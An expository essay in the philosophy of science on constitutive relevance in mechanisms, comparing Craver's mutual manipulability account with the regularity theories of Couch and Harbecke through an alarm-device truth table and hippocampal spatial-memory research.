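# Regularity theories of constitutive relevance and mutual manipulability

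## Which parts of a mechanism count, and the manipulability answer

Philosophers of science who study mechanisms use "constitutive relevance" (or "constitution") for the relation between a part's activity and the activity of a whole system when the part contributes to what the whole does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) characterizes a mechanistic explanation as one that accounts for some capacity or behaviour of a whole by the organization and activities of its components. That capacity or behaviour is called the phenomenon. Most systems contain parts that have nothing to do with a given phenomenon, and a good explanation leaves those out. Philosophers disagree about what makes a part relevant. Regularity theories appeal to sets of parts whose activity guarantees the phenomenon. Their main rival, the mutual manipulability account, appeals to experiments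 in which a scientist changes a part and observes the whole, then changes the whole and observes the part.

Couch uses the human eye as an example throughout *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*. When the eye tells colours apart, light enters through the pupil and strikes the receptor cells of the retina. Pigment molecules in those cells react to the light and start a neural signal, which the optic nerve carries out of the back of the eye. The receptors plainly contribute to this process, but the waste products floating in the eye do not. Both are parts of the eye, but only the receptors are components (also called constituents) of the mechanism for telling colours apart.

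A part is a constituent only relative to some phenomenon. An eye discriminates brightness, judges distance and detects motion, and different parts matter for different jobs. The lens focuses light, but Couch leaves it out when the job is only to pick up information from the light. Craver, Glennan and Povich make the same point about a roundworm in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. They hold that mechanisms are always of things the worm does, like backing away from a touch on the head, and not of the worm as such.

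### Craver's three clauses

Carl Craver brought the problem to philosophers' attention in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, where he complained that they had studied causal relevance at length but almost ignored constitutive relevance. His answer starts from what neuroscientists do in the laboratory. They inhibit a part to see whether the system still works, or stimulate it to see whether the system responds. They also activate the whole system and record what the part does.

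Call the whole system S and its activity ψ, and call the part X and its activity φ. In the restatement that Craver and colleagues give, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if three things hold:

1. X is a part of S.
2. Under the conditions that the explanation is about, at least one change in X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing (bottom-up change).
3. Under those same conditions, at least one change in S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing (top-down change).

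Craver made the second and third clauses more precise with two functions, f and g. If an ideal intervention (defined below) sets φ to φ₁, then ψ takes the value f(φ₁). If an ideal intervention sets ψ to ψ₁, then φ takes the value g(ψ₁). The functions only specify which value goes with which.

Couch uses the pupil as an example, with the eye's handling of brightness as the phenomenon. For the bottom-up test, researchers widen the pupil with Cyclogyl drops and check whether brightness discrimination changes. For the top-down test, they change brightness discrimination by blocking the incoming light and check whether the pupil responds. If both tests are positive, the pupil is relevant to the phenomenon.

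Craver required both directions in order to separate components from several kinds of non-component, including "sterile effects" and "background conditions" (quoted in Baumgartner and Casini (2025), *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). A sterile effect is a by-product that changes whenever the system works, but intervening on it makes no difference to the system. It therefore passes the top-down test and fails the bottom-up one. A background condition tends to do the opposite. For example, puncturing the wall of the eyeball impairs colour vision, but the wall does not change when the eye starts to tell colours apart.

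For irrelevance Craver gave a separate condition. To establish that a part is irrelevant, it is enough to show that changing the part never changes the phenomenon and that changing the phenomenon never changes the part. The waste products in the eye presumably meet that condition, provided one respects the phrase about conditions. (Pack enough debris into an eye and it will stop telling colours apart, but nobody who asks how a healthy eye does it is asking about that.)

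The mutual manipulability account gives one sufficient condition for relevance and another for irrelevance, and critics and defenders disagree about what the two conditions jointly imply. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, read them as a complete definition, on which a part is a constituent if and only if it passes both tests. Craver and colleagues answer that this misplaces a negation. The condition for irrelevance requires a part to fail both tests, so the account doesn't classify a part that passes only one. On the wording of the 2007 passage, they seem to be right. But sterile effects and background conditions pass only one test, so on this weaker reading the account neither counts them as constituents nor excludes them, although excluding them was a large part of its purpose.

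### Ideal interventions and the fat-handedness objection

An experiment shows that X matters to Y only if the experimenter changed Y through X. Suppose the drops that widen the pupil also clouded the lens. Brightness discrimination would change, but nobody could tell whether the pupil or the lens was responsible. A manipulation that directly changes two variables at once, as this one does, is called fat-handed.

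Craver borrowed the remedy from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y is a manipulation that changes Y, if it changes Y at all, only through the change in X. Woodward's full definition, which Baumgartner and Gebharter quote, has four requirements:

- The intervention causes the change in X.
- It acts as a switch that takes over control of X from X's other causes.
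- Every causal path from the intervention to Y runs through X.
- The intervention is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts along a path that bypasses X.

Such an intervention only has to be logically possible, as Schindler (2013) points out in *Mechanistic explanation*. It need not be physically possible, let alone something a human being could carry out.

That standard causes no special trouble for bottom-up tests, but Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that top-down tests cannot meet it. A phenomenon cannot change unless at least one of its constituents changes (philosophers say that the phenomenon supervenes on its constituents). So any manipulation that changes the phenomenon also changes a constituent. Neither change causes the other, because constitution is not causation. The manipulation must therefore reach the constituent along a causal path that does not run through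 the phenomenon, and an ideal intervention on the phenomenon may not have such a path. Hence no ideal intervention on a phenomenon ever changes its constituents, and the third clause of Craver's account cannot be satisfied.

Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. When it folds, certain cells at the leaf joints release potassium ions, lose pressure and collapse. The touch is a common cause of the folding and the ion release, and it does not affect the ions by way of the folding. Touching the whole plant and then measuring the ions therefore only looks like a top-down intervention. Couch's top-down test on the pupil has the same defect, since the change in the light acts on the pupil directly. A manipulation that changes one constituent, which then changes another, does not help either, because this path also bypasses the phenomenon.

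Baumgartner and Casini note that how serious this problem is depends on the logical form of the account. If passing both tests is necessary for being a constituent, nothing has any constituents, which is absurd. If passing both tests is only sufficient, the account is correct but vacuous, because no experiment can produce the test result it requires.

Craver and colleagues take the difficulty seriously, though they dislike calling it fat-handedness. Ordinary fat-handedness is a contingent defect that a more careful experimenter with better drops might avoid, whereas here the overlap is unavoidable because the part belongs to the whole. They also show that the argument needs only parthood, not supervenience. Bert Leuridan escapes it by treating constitution as causal, but then every phenomenon and its constituents cause each other in a loop, which most philosophers of mechanism find worse.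 Craver and colleagues have instead rewritten the top-down clause. The objection to the 2007 version still has defenders, including Kistler (2025), who repeats in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* that the requirements on interventions make mutual manipulability of mechanisms and their constituents impossible.

Couch has a different objection, which would hold even if top-down interventions were perfectly possible. He argues that the three clauses give a way to establish that a part is relevant but don't define relevance. Craver told Couch that he did intend the account to be about evidence. But Schindler finds passages in the book that suggest otherwise, notably a claim that all constitutive dependence runs in both directions, which is about the relation itself rather than how to detect it. That claim also raises a problem. A mechanism is supposed to explain its phenomenon, and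 if the dependence is symmetrical, something else has to rule out the phenomenon explaining the mechanism. Reading the account as being about evidence removes this problem but leaves the relation undefined.

### On, off, and an alarm device

Regularity theories are meant to supply the definition using Boolean logic, in which everything is either on or off. Craver and colleagues make the same simplification when they describe many interlevel experiments.

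Each letter stands for something that is on (1) or off (0). "Not A", written ¬A, holds when A is off. "A and B", written A ∧ B, holds when both are on. "A or B", written A ∨ B, holds when at least one of them is on. A condition is sufficient for P if P is on in every possible state in which the condition holds. It is necessary for P if it holds in every possible state in which P is on. In ordinary speech "sufficient" can suggest that one thing brings another about, but in a Boolean formula it implies neither that nor anything about which came first.

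Now take an alarm device with four parts, A, B, C and D. The device responds exactly when A and B are both active or C is active. With P for the response, the formula is

P ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ C

where the double arrow means that the left side is on in exactly the states in which the right side holds. Part D is idle. It sits in the casing, it can be active or inactive like the others, and it makes no difference to P. (P stands for the response of the device as a whole, with the activity of the parts going on inside it. It does not stand for some later effect of the alarm, such as a guard turning up.) Four parts with two values each give 2⁴ = 16 possible states:

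| State | A | B | C | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
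| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P occurs in 10 of the states. C is on in eight states and P occurs in all eight, so C is sufficient for P. C is not necessary, because P also occurs in states 3 and 4, where A and B are on and C is off. A by itself is neither sufficient nor necessary, because P does not occur in states 7 and 8, where A is on, but does occur in state 9, where A is off. The formula (A ∧ B) ∨ C is both sufficient and necessary for P.

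The table also shows how the bottom-up test works. Each part can be switched under eight settings of the other three. Switching A changes P in only two of these, where B is on and C is off. Switching B also changes P in two, switching C in six, and switching D in none. An experimenter who left C on throughout would find that switching A never changes P, which is why Craver's clause needs its phrase about the relevant conditions.

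The top-down test faces the fat-handedness objection here, because no two rows of the table differ in P while agreeing on A, B and C. Starting from state 16, one can make the alarm respond only by moving to a state where C is on or where A and B are both on, which changes constituents along with the response.

Sufficiency alone does not identify the right parts, though. "A and B and D" is also sufficient for P, because it holds in states 1 and 3 and P occurs in both. This condition includes the idle part, so a definition needs a way to exclude such parts.

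Regularity theorists such as Couch propose that a part is a constituent if it belongs to some set of parts whose joint activity is sufficient for the phenomenon but would not be sufficient without that part. Couch adapts this rule from J. L. Mackie's INUS conditions in the theory of causation. It makes A, B and C constituents of the alarm's response, but not D, because any sufficient set that includes D would still be sufficient without it.

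## Mackie's INUS conditions applied to parts

Mackie (1965) introduced INUS conditions in *Causes and Conditions* to explain what people mean when they call one event the cause of another. He imagines a house that catches fire and experts who conclude that a short circuit caused it. The experts know that an overturned oil stove would also have started a fire, so they don't mean that the short circuit was the only possible cause. They also know that a fire requires inflammable material nearby and no automatic sprinkler in just the right spot, so they don't mean that a short circuit is enough by itself. Couch, who retells the example, adds oxygen to these requirements.

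The short circuit, the inflammable material, the oxygen and the absence of a sprinkler together form one condition that is sufficient for the fire. The overturned stove, with whatever else it needs, forms another. Mackie suggests that when people speak of the cause of an event they often have in mind one member of such a set. INUS abbreviates his description of that member:

- Insufficient: the short circuit would not have started a fire by itself.
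- Non-redundant: the rest of the set would not have started a fire without the short circuit.
- Unnecessary: a fire could have started without this set.
- Sufficient: the set as a whole guaranteed a fire.

"Insufficient" and "non-redundant" describe the short circuit, while "unnecessary" and "sufficient" describe the whole set. Mackie himself wrote "necessary" instead of "non-redundant", but he explains that a replaceable factor can still count as an INUS condition. Even if a dropped match would have lit the same material, the short circuit is not redundant in the set it belongs to.

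His formal definition, in the notation of the alarm device, runs as follows. A is an INUS condition of P if and only if, for some X and some Y,

- (A ∧ X) ∨ Y is necessary and sufficient for P,
- A is not sufficient for P, and
- X is not sufficient for P.

X is the rest of A's set, and Y covers all the other ways of getting P. The formula for the alarm was (A ∧ B) ∨ C, so for part A, X is B and Y is C. The table shows that A is not sufficient. B is not sufficient either, because the response does not occur in states 11 and 12. So A is an INUS condition of the response, and the same reasoning with A and B swapped shows that B is one too.

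To test whether A is redundant, one deletes A from the condition and checks whether the weaker condition, which leaves open whether A holds, still guarantees P. Strevens (2007) points out in *Mackie Remixed* that the test does not replace A with ¬A.

Part C is sufficient for the response by itself, so it does not fit the definition. It does fit Mackie's looser term, "at least an INUS condition". A factor A is at least an INUS condition of P if P has a necessary and sufficient condition of the form (A ∧ X) ∨ Y, A ∨ Y, A ∧ X, or simply A. The condition for the response has the second form, with C in the place of A.

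### The background field

Hardly any condition is strictly sufficient for anything. The house would not have burned if a nuclear explosion had destroyed the Earth just after the short circuit, so a strictly sufficient condition would have to include the absence of such an explosion, and much else. Mackie avoids this problem by judging conditions only within a "causal field", a range of cases in which the effect sometimes occurs and sometimes doesn't. The cause distinguishes the cases with the effect from those without it. For the fire, the field is the history of that house, and the destruction of the Earth falls outside it.

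What can count as a cause depends on the field. If someone asks what gives human beings influenza, the virus is part of the answer. If they ask why only some of the people who have the virus fall ill, the virus is present throughout the field, so it can't make the difference. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether one treats a feature as a condition or as part of the field, provided one doesn't treat it as both.

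The alarm table also assumes a field. Suppose the device runs on a battery. All sixteen rows take for granted that the battery is charged. If one counts the battery as a fifth part, E, the formula becomes

P ↔ (A ∧ B ∧ E) ∨ (C ∧ E)

and the battery is now an INUS condition of the response. So is C, which is no longer sufficient by itself.

In his 1974 book *The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie separated the ordinary idea of a cause from the regularities in the world that support it. Ennis (1982), in *Mackie's Singular Causality and Linked Overdetermination*, quotes Mackie's statement of the ordinary idea: a cause is "necessary in the circumstances for and causally prior to" its effect. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, a set of reading notes, explains that "necessary in the circumstances" means that, in the circumstances, the effect would not have occurred if the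 cause had not. INUS conditions describe the supporting regularities. A regularity with the right structure entitles someone to say that the house would not have burned without the short circuit.

### Couch's definition of a relevant part

Couch proposes that a component stands to the phenomenon much as the short circuit stands to the fire. On his definition, a part is relevant if it is an insufficient but non-redundant part of a mechanism which realizes some capacity, and which is sufficient but not necessary for that capacity. ("Capacity" is his word for the phenomenon. A mechanism realizes a capacity, roughly, when having the mechanism is what gives the system the capacity.)

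The receptors in the retina are not sufficient for colour discrimination, because the pupil must also let in light and the optic nerve must carry the signal away. The other parts are not sufficient without the receptors either. The whole mechanism is sufficient, but it may not be necessary, since a different mechanism might do the same job in another individual.

Couch's schematic example is a structure ABCD that realizes a capacity F (the letters are unrelated to the alarm). F needs only A, B and C. Without D, ABC is still sufficient for F, so D is redundant. Deleting A, B or C from ABC leaves a structure that is not sufficient. So A, B and C are relevant parts and D is not, and the mechanism for F is ABC together with its organization. Couch includes the organization because the same three parts in a heap would presumably not realize F. Since the definition covers only parts, the organization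 must be either a further condition or part of the field.

Read strictly, the definition is a little too narrow. It excludes a part that is sufficient by itself, like C in the alarm. If only one mechanism could realize a capacity, that mechanism would be necessary, so the definition would also exclude all of its parts. Mackie's "at least an INUS condition" solves both problems and is compatible with Couch's argument.

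The causal field raises a bigger problem, which Couch does not discuss. Puncturing the wall of the eyeball stops the eye telling colours apart. If the wall is one of the conditions, it is non-redundant and Couch has to call it a component, but if it belongs to the field, it isn't a candidate. Choosing arbitrarily between these options does little harm when investigating a fire, but it matters more when working out what a mechanism consists of. Craver wanted his two tests to exclude background conditions of this kind, and the INUS rule provides no other way to exclude them.

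### Evidence for relevance and relevance itself

Couch offers his definition because he thinks that Craver's mutual manipulability account left a gap where a definition should be. His argument has four premises:

1. Constitutive relevance is a relation in the world between a part and something that the whole does.
2. An account of a relation has to explain what the relation consists in.
3. Craver explains how researchers can establish that a part is relevant.
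4. Explaining how to establish that a relation holds is not the same as explaining what it consists in.

Couch concludes that Craver has given an account of the evidence for relevance and not of relevance itself.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is about how to read Craver's book. Couch cites a passage in which Craver calls being able to manipulate things "crucial evidence" for explanatory relationships, and another about what is sufficient "to establish" relevance. Craver's personal communication to Couch supports the same reading, and Craver and colleagues confirmed it in print ten years later. They write that mutual manipulability answered "the epistemological question" of how researchers know that a part is relevant, and that many readers have mistaken it for a thesis about what relevance is. They explain relevance itself as "causal betweenness", on which a component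 lies on a causal path between the phenomenon's input and its output.

Couch also gives a weaker supporting argument. He says that Craver offers only a sufficient condition for relevance, so there may be kinds of relevance that the account does not cover. But Couch's quotation from Craver stops just before the sentence that gives the condition for irrelevance, which Baumgartner and Casini include in their longer quotation. They also point out that Craver uses failed tests to exclude things, such as the changes in blood flow that accompany mental tasks. Craver therefore says more about non-components than Couch allows. This doesn't affect the third premise, though, because the sentence about irrelevance also begins with "To establish".

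Craver was writing about scientific explanation, so someone might object that he didn't need to give a metaphysical definition. Couch replies that Craver himself relies on metaphysical notions such as realization and supervenience, and presents his view as an alternative to metaphysical accounts of realization. This reply is fair, but it shows only that Craver had reason to supply a definition.

The argument also doesn't rule out defining relevance in terms of manipulability. Stuart Glennan made the same complaint about Woodward's theory of causation, and Woodward denied that his theory was only about evidence. A philosopher could likewise say that relevance consists in what would happen under certain interventions, whether or not anyone carries them out. Couch doesn't address that possibility because Craver didn't adopt it. But such a definition faces the fat-handedness objection and would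 leave every phenomenon without constituents. Craver's 2007 account is more defensible as an account of evidence.

### What changes when the relation is not causal

A cause and its effect are distinct events, and the effect normally follows the cause, as when someone flips a switch and a light comes on. Couch thinks that a mechanism's capacity, by contrast, is present at the same time as the mechanism and is not a further event that the mechanism brings about. On this view, the connection is also tighter than a causal one. With different laws of nature, the same short circuit might not burn the house down, whereas Couch holds that the presence of the mechanism "metaphysically" ensures the presence of the capacity.

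The remaining difference concerns direction. INUS conditions are symmetric, or nearly so. In the alarm, P ∧ ¬C is sufficient for A, because the response occurs with C off only in states 3 and 4, and A is on in both. Neither conjunct is sufficient by itself, since P is on without A in state 9, and C is off without A in state 11. So the response is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for A, just as A is a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for the response. Mackie accepts this result for causes, provided that A too has some necessary and sufficient condition in the field. In the alarm, that condition would have to include whatever switches A on. He concludes that causation must also involve a "causal priority" that runs from cause to effect.

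Couch adopts the symmetry but not the priority. He says that relevance is symmetrical on his account, as it is on Craver's, while realization is not. This seems to concede too much, because his definition requires a relevant part to belong to a mechanism that realizes the capacity, and P ∧ ¬C is not a mechanism that realizes the activity of part A. The logical pattern is symmetric, but relevance as he defines it is not, because realization has a direction. This asymmetry also helps with the worry about Craver's account that symmetrical dependence would let the phenomenon explain the mechanism. However, the definition then depends heavily on realization, which Couch does not define.

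### Necessity

Couch does not analyse necessity either. He uses the word in a restricted way, so that a component can be necessary on a particular occasion, given the sequence of events that actually took place, even if something else could have replaced it. He applies this to a person with a spare kidney. Beyond that, he says only that some suitable account of necessity must exist, and he points out that Mackie's notion of an INUS condition does not depend on any particular analysis either.

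Mackie provisionally treats "S is sufficient for T in a field" as equivalent to "every case of S in the field is a case of T", and "S is necessary for T in a field" as equivalent to "every case of T in the field is a case of S". These conditions are too easy to satisfy for single events. If the house has burned only once, and there was a short circuit at the time, then every fire in the house has come with a short circuit. Mackie therefore requires the generalization to follow from wider generalizations together with facts about the house.

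Couch cannot simply borrow this, because a generalization about what always occurs together does not provide the metaphysical guarantee he wants. He says instead that mechanisms are sufficient "in the sense of realization". His account is useful for identifying which parts of the realizing structure matter, but it presupposes an understanding of realization, so it does not explain relevance from scratch.

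Couch suggests that Strevens's revision of Mackie might help. Strevens wants to block a logical trick that turns an idle part into an INUS condition, and the trick works on Couch's own example. In that example, ABC is sufficient for F without the idle part D. But A can be replaced with two conditions, "D is present" and "either D is absent or A is present". Together these entail that A is present, so with B and C they are still sufficient for F. D now counts as an INUS condition because it is no longer redundant. Without it, the remaining conditions could hold when A and D are both absent.

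The *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* contain a version of this trick, and the only solution they offer is to exclude disjunctive ("either-or") conditions. Couch has good reason to exclude them, since his conditions are supposed to be parts, and "either D is absent or A is present" is not a part of anything.

Strevens's own solution is to call a set of conditions "causally sufficient" for an event only if each step in deriving the event from them corresponds to a real causal influence, of the kind that the laws of physics describe. The step from D and the either-or condition to A is logically valid, but no physical process corresponds to it, so D is excluded. The same requirement rules out regularities between causally unconnected events, such as Mackie's Manchester hooters. Strevens takes facts about causal influence as given and says that he is not trying to reduce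 causation to anything else.

This remedy does not carry over to constitution unchanged. Couch denies that a mechanism causes its capacity, so the last step, from ABC to F, would involve no causal influence, and no mechanism would be sufficient for its own capacity in Strevens's sense. One could require a constitutive link at that step instead, but a constitutive link is what Couch set out to define. One could also treat F as a process with an input and an output, and require causal influence only between the two. D would then be irrelevant because it does not influence the output. But this comes very close to the causal betweenness of Craver and colleagues, and it is hard to reconcile with Couch's insistence that the relation is not causal.

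### Chance

INUS conditions exist only where something is sufficient for the outcome. Mackie assumes that the phenomenon under study has some necessary and sufficient condition in the field, though he does not need every event to have a cause. Strevens also restricts himself to deterministic processes, so his revision does not avoid the assumption. Couch acknowledges in a footnote that his account inherits it, and that every mechanistic explanation would then logically entail what it explains. Craver denies that explanations are arguments of that sort. Couch is not sure that Craver is right and does not pursue the matter.

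Suppose the alarm device develops a fault, so that with A and B on and C off it responds only nine times out of ten. A and B together no longer guarantee the response. Unless some further factor completes a set that does, they no longer qualify as relevant parts, even though they clearly still contribute to the response. A defender can say there must be such a factor, perhaps a loose wire, that determines whether the device responds. There often is one, but a definition of relevance shouldn't depend on there being one.

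Mackie later loosened the link between causes and sufficiency. According to the *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he used an example about a candy machine to argue that a cause need not be sufficient in the strong sense that it would not have occurred if the effect had not been going to occur. Couch can't loosen the sufficiency requirement in this way, because sufficiency ties the mechanism to its capacity.

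He could try moving the chance inside the mechanism. Suppose that A and B act on a relay that closes nine times out of ten, and that the response always occurs when the relay closes. Adding the relay's closing to the set makes the set sufficient again. But the relay's closing is sufficient for the final response without A and B, so they are redundant if the phenomenon is only that response. They are not redundant if the phenomenon is the whole process that begins with them. Whether A and B are redundant therefore depends on how one describes the phenomenon.

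## Constitution defined by minimal sufficient conditions

Jens Harbecke published his own regularity theory in 2010, a year before Couch's paper, and restated it in 2015 and 2019. Like Couch, he assumes that a mechanism guarantees its phenomenon. He thinks cognitive scientists also expect a phenomenon to occur whenever its neural mechanism is in place, and never to occur without some neural mechanism. But he replaces Couch's unexplained notion of realization with a condition about where the mechanism and the phenomenon are located.

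On his definition, a type φ constitutes a type ψ if and only if:

1. φ belongs to a minimal sufficient condition φ ∧ X₁ of ψ.
2. φ ∧ X₁ is one disjunct of (φ ∧ X₁) ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ, where every disjunct is a minimal sufficient condition of ψ and the whole disjunction is minimally necessary for ψ.
3. If φ and X₁ occur together, then (a) their instances are part of an instance of ψ, and (b) that instance of ψ is part of the instances of φ and X₁ taken together.

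A type is a kind of occurrence, such as the activation of a certain receptor, and its instances are particular cases of it. Each X stands for a conjunction of types. A minimal sufficient condition guarantees ψ, but would not if any of its types were removed. A disjunction is minimally necessary if at least one disjunct holds whenever ψ occurs, and removing any disjunct would make this false. Regularity theorists call a disjunction that meets clause 2 a minimal theory of ψ.

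Because X₁ may be empty and there may be only one disjunct, the definition covers a part that is sufficient by itself, like C in the alarm device, and the parts of a mechanism that has no alternatives. Couch's wording, read strictly, excludes both. Since φ is usually only one member of its condition, Harbecke calls the relation partial constitution. Complete constitution is the limiting case in which the condition includes all the constituents at a given level.

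Clause 3, the parthood clause, requires (a) that the mechanism lie within the phenomenon and (b) that the phenomenon lie within the mechanism. Harbecke defends (b) with the example of a rat that is learning something. It would be strange if the neural mechanism were in the rat while some of the learning took place outside it. If some of the learning did take place outside, something there would also have to belong to the mechanism.

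### Types and regions

Craver's three clauses are about a particular part and a particular system, whereas Harbecke starts with types and derives claims about single cases from claims about types. A regularity needs repeated instances, which is why Mackie had trouble accounting for a house that burns only once. Harbecke also points out that scientists are usually interested in kinds of events. For example, a neuroscientist who blocks a receptor in one rat wants to learn about rats in general.

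A regularity also requires something that has both properties. The rat learns, but the active receptor doesn't. Harbecke therefore makes regions of space and time the only individuals in his theory. A receptor's property of being active becomes a region's property of hosting an active receptor, and learning becomes a property of a region too. A type is then a set of regions. This removes the distinction between entities and activities that most philosophers of mechanism draw. It also makes parthood simple, because one region is part of another if it lies inside it. Harbecke leaves only parthood in space and time undefined.

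The disadvantage is that there are far too many regions. Harbecke discusses John Haugeland's puzzle about a television set divided into 100,000 equal cubes. Not all of the cubes are constituents of what the television does, and Harbecke replies that minimality excludes any cube in which nothing relevant happens. But a cube containing half of an essential transistor is not redundant, even though no engineer would list it as a component. To exclude it, Harbecke has to rely on his restriction to "mechanistic types", specific kinds of entities engaged in specific activities.

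The same restriction has to block the trick that worried Strevens, in which an idle part D becomes non-redundant when combined with the condition "D is absent or A is present". That condition has a set of regions, like any other. Harbecke can't exclude it by requiring types to be logically independent, because he rejects that requirement to leave open whether facts about memory follow logically from facts about receptors.

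### The alarm device by deletion

One can find the minimal theory of the alarm's response by starting with too much and deleting. The response P occurs in ten of the sixteen states, and a full description of any of the ten is a sufficient condition. State 3, for instance, gives A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ∧ D. The next step is to delete one factor at a time and check whether what remains still guarantees P:

| Condition | States in which it holds | Does P occur in all of them? |
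|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B ∧ ¬C ∧ D | 3 | yes |
| A ∧ B ∧ ¬C | 3, 4 | yes |
| A ∧ B | 1 to 4 | yes |
| A | 1 to 8 | no (7 and 8) |
| B | 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 | no (11 and 12) |

Deletion has to stop at A ∧ B. State 4 leads to the same result, while states 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14 lead to C. In states 1 and 2 the result depends on the order of deletion. Deleting C before either A or B leaves A ∧ B, while deleting A or B before C leaves C. To be sure of finding every minimal sufficient condition, one has to try every order.

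D never survives, whatever the order. Suppose that some condition K guaranteed P together with D but not without it. Then there would be a state in which K holds, D is off and P does not occur, and switching D on in that state would make P occur. The table contains no such pair of states. (The argument assumes that all sixteen combinations are possible.)

The ten full descriptions have become ten disjuncts, each either A ∧ B or C. One deletes disjuncts as long as some remaining disjunct still holds whenever P occurs. This removes the eight repetitions. A ∧ B has to stay because only it covers states 3 and 4, and C has to stay because only it covers six of the other states. The result is (A ∧ B) ∨ C, so A, B and C satisfy the first two clauses and D does not.

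In other devices, this second round of deletion removes more than repetitions. For example, a device might respond exactly when A and B are both on, or A is off and C is on. If B and C are both on, one of these two conditions must hold, whether A is on or off. B ∧ C is therefore a minimal sufficient condition of the response, but also a superfluous disjunct. Deleting it doesn't change which parts count, since B and C also occur in the other disjuncts. But when some combinations of factors never occur, a superfluous disjunct may be the only one that contains a certain factor, and then whether that factor counts depends on the deletion.

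Parts that act on each other need more care. Suppose that A and B work through a relay R, which closes exactly when both are on and then guarantees the response. A ∧ B ∧ R is not minimal, because A ∧ B and R are each sufficient. The device now has two minimal theories, (A ∧ B) ∨ C and R ∨ C. Harbecke deals with such cases by dividing a mechanism into "slices", which are sets of parts in which no part is a causal descendant of another. A and B belong to one slice and R to another. Each slice supplies a minimal sufficient condition, so A, B and R all pass the first two clauses. This is better than calling A and B redundant merely because they act through a relay.

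The parthood clause is harder to apply. Half (a) holds because A, B and C lie inside the device and their activity takes place within its response. But in state 14 only C is on, so half (b) requires the whole response to fit inside the region that C occupies, which is awkward if the response belongs to the whole device.

### Spatial memory in rats

Harbecke's main scientific example is spatial learning in rats. Neuroscientists knew early on that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, impairs learning. In 1973 Bliss and Lømo described long-term potentiation in rabbits. This is a lasting increase in the strength of synapses, the contacts between nerve cells, after high-frequency stimulation. It looked like the sort of change a memory mechanism would need. Harris and colleagues showed in 1984 that potentiation in the hippocampus involves the NMDA receptor, a molecule on the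 receiving side of the synapse. Morris and colleagues then blocked these receptors in rats navigating a water maze, which impaired the rats' spatial learning much as damage to the hippocampus does.

Neuroscientists can also explain how the receptor works. At rest, magnesium ions block its channel. Strong stimulation expels them, and calcium flows in. The calcium activates enzymes that make the receiving cell more sensitive, sometimes for several hours.

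Harbecke's reconstruction uses four types:

- F: NMDA receptors are active at the synapses of pyramidal cells (a kind of nerve cell) in CA1, a region of the hippocampus.
- G: long-term potentiation occurs in pyramidal cells of the hippocampus.
- H: the hippocampus generates a spatial map.
- I: the rat develops a spatial memory.

He writes the explanation as a chain of three formulas, where ⇒c abbreviates the clauses of his definition:

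(F ∧ X₁) ∨ Y₁ ⇒c G

(G ∧ X₂) ∨ Y₂ ⇒c H

(H ∧ X₃) ∨ Y₃ ⇒c I

Each X stands for whatever else the condition requires, and each Y for alternative conditions. According to the first formula, active NMDA receptors and certain other factors together form a minimal sufficient condition for potentiation in the same place at the same time, and there may be other such conditions. Harbecke holds that this is roughly what neuroscientists mean when they write that one process "underlies" or "contributes to" another.

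As research goes on, known factors replace the placeholders. If researchers identify two further constituents of G, perhaps other receptors, the first formula becomes (F ∧ F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ X₁′) ∨ Y₁ ⇒c G, where X₁′ covers what is still missing. If nothing is missing, X₁′ disappears. If there were also no alternatives, Y₁ would disappear too, and Harbecke would identify potentiation with the combination F ∧ F₁ ∧ F₂.

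He thinks there are alternatives. In 2015 he cited Grover and Teyler (1992) for a form of potentiation that doesn't depend on NMDA receptors, and he located it in CA3, another region of the hippocampus. Potentiation in CA3 would be an alternative condition for G only if G covers the whole hippocampus, and his descriptions of G vary between the whole hippocampus and CA1. But the title of Grover and Teyler's paper, listed in the references of Harbecke (2018), *Constitutive Inference and the Problem of a Complete Variation of Factors*, places the finding in CA1. This potentiation is therefore an alternative on either description, and his mistake about the region doesn't affect his argument.

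An open formula can be true before anyone can complete it. An engineer who has discovered only that part A matters to the alarm can write P ↔ (A ∧ X) ∨ Y, and finding B and C later does not show that she was wrong. This lets Harbecke treat an incomplete theory as a partial explanation. But the formula adds hardly anything to the claim that A is a constituent, and the engineer can't predict the response from A because she doesn't know what else is needed.

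Open formulas are also hard to refute, as a dispute about the rat case shows. In *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition*, Taylor, Bus and colleagues (2014) studied mice genetically modified to lack NMDA receptors in CA1 and a neighbouring region. Potentiation could not be induced in the main pathway into CA1 in these mice. But Taylor and colleagues conclude that the receptors matter for inhibiting behaviour and not for encoding associative spatial memories. If they are right, the first formula may still be true, but the path from potentiation to memory is in doubt.

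A defender of the chain can reply that these mice form memories in some other way, which belongs in Y₂ or Y₃. Showing that potentiation is not a constituent of the spatial map would require showing that it is redundant in every sufficient condition, which no single experiment can do. The definition makes the claim's meaning clear, but it provides little reason to abandon the claim as long as the placeholders are open.

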